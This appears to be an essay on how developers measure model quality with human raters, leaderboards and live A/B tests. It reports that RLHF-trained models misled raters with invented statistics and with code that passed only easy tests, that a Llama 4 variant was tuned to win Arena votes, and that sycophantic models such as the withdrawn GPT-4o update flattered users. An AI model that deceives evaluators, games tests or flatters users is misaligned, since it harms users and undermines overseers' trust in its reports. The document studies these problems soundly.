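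An authority can make that decision openly. In the DICES data, Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. The experts judged 30% of all conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and 4% safe when the majority judged them unsafe. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed, or they may have been applying a stricter policy, which they had helped to write. Their ruling is the right label for whether a reply breaks company policy, but it is only one more opinion on whether users would find the reply harmful, and for that question the developer should keep the other ratings alongside it.

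Some items will stay unresolved even after a rewrite and a second round. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on these items. If 20 of 1,000 responses are clearly unsafe and another 30 could reasonably go either way, the unsafe rate is between 2% and 5%. A developer whose limit for release is 3% would have to settle at least some of the 30 before it could claim to have met the limit.

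## Checking whether raters can see a trained model's errors

When four of ten raters object to a response, the developer knows to look into it, but when all ten overlook an error, they agree and nothing in the ratings reveals it. A rater gives a false positive by accepting a wrong or unsafe response as right or safe. Developers can only count false positives on responses whose errors they already know about.

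Reinforcement learning can make false positives more common even if the raters don't change. For example, a model might give correct answers half the time, clumsy mistakes 40% of the time and persuasive mistakes 10% of the time. If raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the clumsy mistakes and 80% of the persuasive ones, overall approval is 61%. Training makes approved answers more likely, either by making the model right more often or by making its mistakes more persuasive. If only the mistakes change, so that 10% of all answers are clumsy mistakes and 40% are persuasive ones, approval rises to 79% with no gain in accuracy. The share of wrong answers that raters approve more than doubles, from 32% to 68%.

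Unlike random rater error, these errors favour the model that has trained on the raters' approval.

### An experiment with reading questions and code

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on people. They chose two tasks whose answers they could check.

The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

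The researchers used two small models with 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated raters with software. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the software rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

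Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers with the passage in front of them. They had three minutes per answer, though reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All the raters had passed a trial round that screened out careless or gullible candidates. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

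Training made the models hardly any more correct, but raters approved of their answers more often.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Arena reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

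An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

In each setting, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors when judging the trained model, so a few easily fooled raters can't explain the result. The raters also didn't put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both versions on QuALITY, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

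Before training, the model sometimes contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, for instance by arguing for option A at the start and option B at the end. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing that the model had supported with made-up statistics, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

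The trained model's programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. If the rater had picked four official tests at random, it would have passed all four about once in 200 tries. The rater's tests were evidently much easier, and the reward had trained the model to pass easy tests.

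Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. On 160 of the questions, accuracy rose and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### What a second look at the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and re-ran part of the training. They found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the QuALITY questions correctly. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the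 passage, but the main text doesn't mention the omission. In the re-runs, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, so access to the full passage mattered. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their re-run of the original setup, so the newer model or the reasoning step must account for part of the difference.

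The replication covered only the version with the Arena reward and used no human raters, so we don't know how persuasive the better model's remaining mistakes were. If 28% of its answers were wrong and raters accepted 70% of those, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but approved, compared with 23% for the original model before training. The model would be much more accurate, but its mistakes would be harder to catch.

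*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that shortening texts is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Real raters often lack that time, but the raters in the study had the passage, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

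The programming experiment had milder versions of these faults. Its code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on raters.

So the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models stands. But the QuALITY result is poor evidence about ordinary training, because neither the model nor its reward had proper access to the truth. The programming result is better evidence, though it comes from ten raters and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how far standard training leads models to do so. A developer shouldn't assume that its own raters' false positives will rise by 24 points, or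 that they won't rise at all.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which it gives as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These results are evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but they don't show whether raters could have spotted the misleading language.

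### Why confident answers get through

Raters can notice an answer's tone quickly, but checking its facts may take several searches. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects judgements of accuracy. They instructed models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowd workers mark factual errors without seeing that instruction. For comparison, the researchers carefully labelled 300 examples themselves.

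The crowd workers generally missed factual errors, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, but the mismatch is hard to explain if the crowd workers were judging only the facts.

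Asking raters about one specific kind of error doesn't fully solve this problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the answers were no less factual than others. A bad first impression probably affected the raters' other judgements. When a different group of raters gave overall scores, a factual error lowered an answer's score much less than a refusal did.

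Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that raters were fooled. But a model trained on such scores could become more assertive whether or not it became more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this evidence preliminary.

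### Choosing a model by public vote

Length and formatting can also sway judgements in public voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, where visitors learn the two models' names only after voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, but they can still vote for the longer or more attractive answer without checking either one for errors.

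In April 2025 an unreleased version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the site. LMArena, which ran the site, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the votes for features such as length and formatting, the model fell to fifth. The released version later ranked 32nd.

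LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entrant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed this in its announcement, which credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

Length and formatting can explain the drop from second to fifth, which concerns a single model. The drop to 32nd compares two different models, whose answers may also have differed in friendliness or substance. A low rank doesn't prove that a model is poor. The Decoder notes that scores were often very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its 1417 points got a different model from the one that received that score.

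The entrant was one of many variants that Meta tested. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google in early 2025. A developer could test several variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

Choosing the highest scorer favours lucky variants. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They should overlap, since the two models were identical, but a developer who can choose to publish the better score still benefits from the difference. Among 27 copies of one model, each with a margin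 of error of 21 points, the luckiest would score about 21 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena rightly pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%. The gain shrinks further as new votes come in.

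Selection also favours whatever voters like, and new votes don't remove that effect. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best model, and it is, if voters prefer the more accurate and useful one. If they prefer emoticons, the most popular of 27 variants will tend to be the one with the most emoticons. Such selection is a crude form of the optimisation that reinforcement learning performs, and it can exploit the same weaknesses in human judgement.

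If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes would reduce the effect of luck but not of style. Willison had criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and not disclose the ones that scored poorly.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena prompts rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a training mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an automated grader, not people, had judged the answers. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without gaining general knowledge, but it doesn't show how many human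 votes the model would have won.

### Testing raters with known errors

Developers can measure their raters' false positives directly. They collect responses from the old and new models that they know to be right or wrong, then mix these into the raters' ordinary work without revealing which model wrote each one.

A developer can get known errors by planting them, for example by changing a dose in a correct medical answer or adding a citation to a court case that doesn't exist. Planted errors are easy to make, and the developer knows exactly where they are, but they may not resemble the errors that remain after training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that had been deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on errors from their own trained model. Human raters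 might also be better at spotting planted errors than a trained model's own, so the test should include both. To find the model's own errors, the developer needs questions whose answers it can establish independently, through complete software tests or experts with plenty of time.

The test also needs correct responses, because a rater who rejects everything would never give a false positive. To see what time and expertise contribute, the developer assigns responses at random to different kinds of rater with different time limits. The results might look like this, with 100 responses behind each figure:

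| Rater and time limit | Wrong answers accepted, old model | Wrong answers accepted, new model | Right answers accepted, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 3 minutes | 40 | 64 | 80 |
| Generalist, 15 minutes | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| Specialist, 15 minutes | 15 | 20 | 90 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rises by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the new model's errors are clearly harder for these raters to see. The specialists' rate rises by 5 points, with a margin of about 10, so this test doesn't show whether they were fooled more often. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would require about 440 wrong answers from each model.

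A model can also get a higher approval rate without being more accurate. If both models are right 60% of the time, the generalists given three minutes will approve 64% of the old model's answers and 73.6% of the new one's. The correction that converts a flag rate into a prevalence also converts an approval rate into an estimate of accuracy.

For the new model, where raters accept 64% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, it gives (0.736 − 0.64) / (0.80 − 0.64), or 60%, which is correct. A developer who had tested the raters only on the old model would use 0.40 instead of 0.64 and get 84%. The raters need a new test for each model, because training may have changed the errors they have to find.

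Even with the right figures, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in them when raters accept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Using 66% instead of 64% for the share of wrong answers accepted would lower the estimated accuracy from 60% to 54%. In such cases, it is better to find raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones than to correct the existing raters' scores.

It helps to compare the models on questions that both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, but these questions are probably harder than average. The developer should also test raters on questions that only the new model gets wrong, since those are the errors it would introduce.

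### Time, expertise and practice

More time should help whenever the evidence is available and raters don't get through it, but it also costs more. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for each QuALITY answer and paid $3 for a correct verdict. At that rate, a correct verdict in fifteen minutes would cost $15, and judging 250 answers would cost up to $3,750 instead of $750. They used only one time limit for each task, so their results don't show how many more errors raters would catch with the extra time.

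Raters with specialist knowledge can miss errors too. The programmers in the study were experienced in Python and could run the code, but after the model was trained, they accepted almost half of its wrong programs.

Practice can make raters much more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters matched the labels of more careful raters 75.1% of the time, and majority votes matched them 80.6% of the time. In a later round, more practised individuals from the same pool reached 82.7% without assistance, though some of that gain may have come from better raters being more likely to return.

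### Help from other models

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave a verdict and a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, well above the raters' accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Sending just those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

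The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only reliable improvement. Showing raters two AI arguments, one for each verdict, didn't help.

Showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made them too trusting. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw both were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing only the quotations helped less when the fact-checker was right (79.3%) but did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters). If that holds elsewhere, an assistant should show raters where to look without giving them a verdict.

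Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people who saw the quotations judged the difficult sentences by majority vote, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters judged them. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because the unaided raters had worked in an earlier round. In the last round, practised raters without help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer should therefore keep a group of unaided raters to check whether the assistant is still useful.

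A model asked to write critiques may also invent faults. Jain and colleagues discuss CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticised other models' work. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. It also invented more faults as it found more real ones.

As with safety flags, false critiques can outnumber true ones when most responses are good. If 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, a critic that finds 80 of them and invents a fault in 30% of the right ones will write 350 critiques, of which 270 (77%) are false. A rater who believes every critique will reject more than three good responses for each bad one. A rater who checks them, upholding nine in ten real faults and dismissing nine in ten invented ones, will reject 72 bad responses and only 27 good ones. But the 20 wrong responses that the critic missed will have no critique, and the rater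 may be less suspicious of them.

Jain and colleagues' sentences came from a realistic mix of Gemini's responses, not from errors that had already fooled people. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisted raters has the same limitation. Developers should test an assistant on wrong answers that their own raters have accepted before relying on it.

### Checks that don't depend on persuasion

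If software can check a response, it should do so before a rater sees it. Running all 34 or so official tests on an APPS program catches failures that a rater's two or three simple tests miss, even when the code is hard to read. The same tests can also provide the training reward, as they did when Wen and colleagues trained a model for actual correctness.

Most responses can be checked this way only in part. Software can look up whether a court case exists, for example, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the argument. In the QuALITY experiment, a simple text search would have shown which quotations the model had invented. Raters could then have spent their three minutes on the real quotations, which the model sometimes took out of context to defend a wrong answer.

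## Running an A/B test on live users

Software checks and careful raters can establish whether a response is correct, but not whether it helped the person who asked. An A/B test comes closer to measuring whether it helped. The test randomly assigns users to the new model or the old one, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the model.

### Planning the test

Developers usually assign each user at random to one version of the product. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test in an AI design tool. The software converted each user's permanent ID into a number from 1 to 1,000. Users with 100 of these numbers got the old version and users with another 100 got the new one, so each user saw the same version on every visit. Other developers assign conversations instead, as Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did in *How can we assess human-agent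 interactions?* (2025), a study of the coding agent OpenHands. This produces more data points, but the same person may use both versions, so the test can't show which version brought that person back the next day.

If a test assigned users, the analysis should count users rather than messages, because one person may send 1,000 messages. In its tests of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, Microsoft averages nearly all its measures per user, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). It also caps the number of accepted characters that any one user can contribute, so a few very heavy users can't decide the result.

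Tests usually start small in case the new version is broken. In the design tool's test, each version went to 1% of users for four days, then to 10%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta typically gave each version of its character chatbots 10% of traffic and measured the results over one week. Most of the Copilot tests ran for at least seven days, and some for 14. A full week covers working days and weekends, but it may be too short for the novelty of a new model to wear off.

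Before the test begins, the developer should write down a primary measure, which the change is meant to improve, and guardrail measures, which it must not make worse. Microsoft wanted one of its new Copilot models to respond faster and write fewer tokens. Its guardrails included how many suggestions users accepted, dismissed or ignored. Suggestions appeared 6.8% sooner, the model wrote 59% fewer tokens, and no guardrail got significantly worse.

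A test that finds no significant loss may still have missed one, as Microsoft acknowledges. If the number of accepted suggestions falls by 1%, with a margin of error of 3 points, the true change could be anything from a 4% fall to a 2% rise. A stricter developer would decide in advance that it can tolerate a loss of, say, 2%, and release the model only if the range excludes a larger loss. It would not release this model, because the loss could be as large as 4%.

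Measuring many outcomes also produces false positives. If a change has no effect on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. In a later Copilot test, users dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions, but this result was no longer significant once Microsoft corrected for the number of comparisons.

The last part of the plan is a stopping rule, and the simplest is a fixed end date. A developer who checks the results every day for a week and stops at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 17%. The rule should still let the developer stop at once if the test is causing serious harm.

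An A/B test of a model should keep everything else the same, because small changes to the product can affect the results more than the model does. Microsoft once kept the model fixed and only stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing. Dismissals fell by 22.4%, more than twice the drop in the test of the new model.

### What users' reactions record

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
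|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user felt strongly enough to react | Everyone who said nothing or simply left |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user liked better at that moment | Users who skip the question, and how either conversation would have continued |
| Return visit | The user came back | The reason, and people who left because their problem was solved |
| Retained edit | The user kept what the model wrote | Mistakes that surface later, and advice that the user followed without copying any text |

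OpenHands asks users for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finishes a piece of work, but they rated only about 5% of interactions. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features and found one notable difference, which was that users had written more messages in the rated sessions. The researchers then trained a model to predict the missing ratings and used the real ratings to correct its errors, which narrowed their margins of error by nearly 40%. This works if users who gave no rating would have rated similar sessions similarly to those who did. The 15 features can't show whether that is true, because a disappointed user who closes the window may leave much the same record as a satisfied one.

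Reactions are rarer still in casual chat. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's AI assistant gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages, often at the end of a conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end, when the chatbot thanks them or wishes them good night. Users seldom reward a clarifying question, even if it made the final answer possible, so a model can earn more approval by saying goodbye warmly than by asking what the user meant.

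Return visits can be counted for all users, including those who never react. Han and colleagues found that each ten-point rise in the share of hearts users gave on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. This is some evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction, but people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

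Measures of use can also mislead when they leave out people who didn't use the product. Meta's measure of "engagement depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot. Suppose 100 people send 10 messages each to the old model. A similar group sends the new model just as many, and 20 more people, who would have sent the old model nothing, send it 4 each. Average depth falls from 10 to 9, although nobody is using the chatbot less. Meta also reports engagement breadth, the average share of days on which each person in the group used the chatbot, which would rise here.

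Retained edits come closest to showing that the model's work was useful. Microsoft counts how many accepted characters a programmer has not undone after 30 seconds and after five minutes. But a programmer can easily keep faulty code for five minutes. Microsoft's testers found that one Copilot model wrote the right code but put it in the wrong place, often one or a few lines away. The company's A/B tests had not detected this.

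### Users compared with hired raters

A tenant who asks a model how to get a deposit back knows things that a rater doesn't, such as whether the flat was damaged and whether the landlord answers letters. The tenant will also find out whether the advice worked, but usually gives a thumbs up within minutes of the answer, before learning, for example, that a law it cites doesn't exist. A thumbs down doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, too long or just unwelcome, whereas a developer can ask a hired rater to explain a judgement, check a source or look again.

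In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared ratings from people who had talked to a chatbot with ratings from people who only read the conversations. They started with 1,920 conversations in which participants acted out a happy or unhappy situation with one of four chatbots, then rated it. They then had new readers rate the same conversations, collecting three sets of ratings for each task.

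The readers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. The readers' scores for individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' scores.

The participants' ratings differed between chatbots and between happy and unhappy situations, and the effect of the situation depended on the chatbot. In the readers' ratings, only the difference between chatbots remained significant, so a developer relying on the readers would not have learned that the type of situation mattered.

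Outside readers may miss much of the experience of talking to a chatbot, as Svikhnushina and Pu conclude, but inconsistent ratings would produce a low correlation even if the readers missed nothing. With an alpha of 0.11, the average of three readers' ratings could reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with a perfect measure of quality. The researchers also rejected a quarter of the readers' assignments for poor work. GPT-4, which had detailed instructions, hadn't taken part in the conversations either, but it matched the participants better than the human readers did, with a rank correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.32.

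When the researchers averaged the scores for each chatbot, the correlation between the readers' and participants' scores rose to 0.97, although the rank correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Outside readers may therefore be able to spot a much worse chatbot, but not to tell which conversations went badly. The participants were paid workers playing a role, so the study can't show how either group compares with users who bring their own problems.

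### When users approve of what harms them

Han and colleagues trained one version of Meta's assistant partly to earn heart reactions from users, then tested it on live users. It received 28% more hearts than the version trained without that reward. Its tone also became more cheerful, and pushing this kind of training too far produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The paper's introduction says that training for hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but its results show that scores for both fell in tests before release. Reward models produced those scores, so they are evidence that the goals conflict, not that users were harmed. The goals conflict partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

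Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery from AI models affects people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of the posts. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the percentages may no longer describe current products.

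The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticised them. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the table shows how much higher or lower the average was with the supportive replies.

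| | Imagined disputes | Participants' own disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared AI replies directly, participants who received support also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants trusted replies less when told an AI had written them than when they thought a person had, but the replies influenced their judgement just as much.

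The experiments had no neutral reply because readers tended to take attempts at neutrality as support. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The forum had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who refused to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The scales also measured intentions, not whether anyone later reconciled. Even so, a developer who looked only at ratings and willingness to return would have chosen the flattering model in all three experiments.

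Anthropic has found a similar pattern in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude could leave a person with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In one cluster of cases, Claude repeatedly told people that they were right to think they were being stalked or watched. The researchers used Claude models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs up more often than average.

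Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgement against their own values, and users in these cases often expressed regret. People apparently give lower ratings when they notice harm, but someone who has come to believe a falsehood has no reason to complain about it.

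This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment because users were not randomly assigned to risky and safe conversations. People looking for confirmation may give a thumbs up more readily, whatever the reply. But Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random and also found that people preferred the ones that distorted their judgement, so differences in who gives ratings probably don't fully explain the Anthropic result.

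### A harm too rare for the test

An A/B test can measure the right harm and still miss it. Suppose a developer gives the old and new models to 10,000 users each for a week. In that time, one in 1,000 users of the old model stops taking a prescribed medicine against a doctor's advice. The new model is more agreeable, and it encourages a further one user in 2,000 to do so. The test might produce these results:

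| | Old model | New model | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 (70%) | 7,200 (72%) | +2 points (± 1.3) |
| Users who stopped their medicine | 10 | 15 | +5 users (± 10) |

The rise in satisfaction is clearly significant. The five extra users who stopped their medicine could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from five fewer to 15 more. A test of this size would detect the harm only about 17% of the time. If the developer gave the model to ten million people, about 5,000 more of them would stop their medicine.

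The test would need about 78,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. By then the new model would have persuaded about 39 people to stop their medicine, which is a good reason to look for such behaviour before release.

The calculation also assumes that the developer learns of every case. If only one in five users who stop their medicine mentions it to the chatbot, the test needs about 392,000 users in each group. Some people will stop only after the week is over, and the test won't count them.

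A harm that happened only with the new model would be easier to spot, because the developer could expect about five cases among the new model's 10,000 users and none among the old model's.

### The case for live tests

Supporters of A/B tests can reply that most of these failures come from measuring the wrong things. Cheng and colleagues' experiments had the basic design of an A/B test, with random assignment and a comparison of outcomes. The researchers found the harm because they asked about apologies as well as satisfaction.

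People who choose a new model may be happier than those who keep the old one just because they are keener on technology. Random assignment also rules out that explanation, which hired raters can't do. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined whether language models could replace the people in such tests. They concluded that tests on people are "correct by design", while tests on simulated responses depend on assumptions that are hardest to justify where the simulation would be most useful. The guarantee for tests on people covers only the outcomes the developer measured, the users in the test and the period it ran.

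Real users also bring problems that no evaluation designer thought of, and the answers have consequences for them. A hired rater can compare two plans for leaving a job, but only live use will show that people open the app at two in the morning, write half a sentence, and give up when they get a long reply split under many headings.

Developers can run tests for longer. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a 153-day experiment that randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping sites to different AI sales agents. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, some visitors got a human assistant and 10% got no agent. Including a group with no agent can show whether an agent is better than nothing, which a comparison of two models cannot. A long experiment doesn't necessarily follow each person for long, because a visitor who first arrived on the last day contributed only a day of data. Return visits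 are also still ambiguous in a longer test, because people who have become dependent on a chatbot will keep coming back too.

Harm indicators can help detect harms that are rare or that users don't report. A developer could run a classifier like Anthropic's on the conversations in each group and compare how many it flags. Some warning signs are common enough for an ordinary test. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of the problems they studied in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A test could detect a rise from 8% to 9% with about 12,000 such conversations in each group, if each came from a different user. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of all conversations. Detecting the same proportional rise would take about 1.4 million conversations in each group.

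A developer could also ask for some ratings later. Two weeks after a conversation about a break-up, for example, it could ask users in both groups whether they had followed the advice and whether they were glad they had. Few would answer, and those who still believed something false would probably give the model the top rating. But the question would reach users who had given a thumbs up to a message the model wrote for them, sent it, and regretted it the next morning.

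## When expert testers and A/B tests disagree: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The update had done well in an A/B test, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that something about it was slightly off. OpenAI later published two accounts of what had gone wrong, so outsiders can follow this launch decision more closely than most others.

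### The update and its review

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

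Neither account gives the weights of these signals, but invented numbers can illustrate how harmless changes might add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea, and training scores two answers.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward from users' ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total with 20% weight on users' ratings | 0.70 | 0.58 |
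| Total with 40% weight on users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.66 |

If two changes each added 20 points to the weight on users' ratings, the candid answer would still score higher when OpenAI tested either change alone, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

The update then had to pass several checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it found | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
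| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No reason to stop the launch | People who want reassurance are not malicious |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |
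| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | All these measures can rise when a model flatters people |

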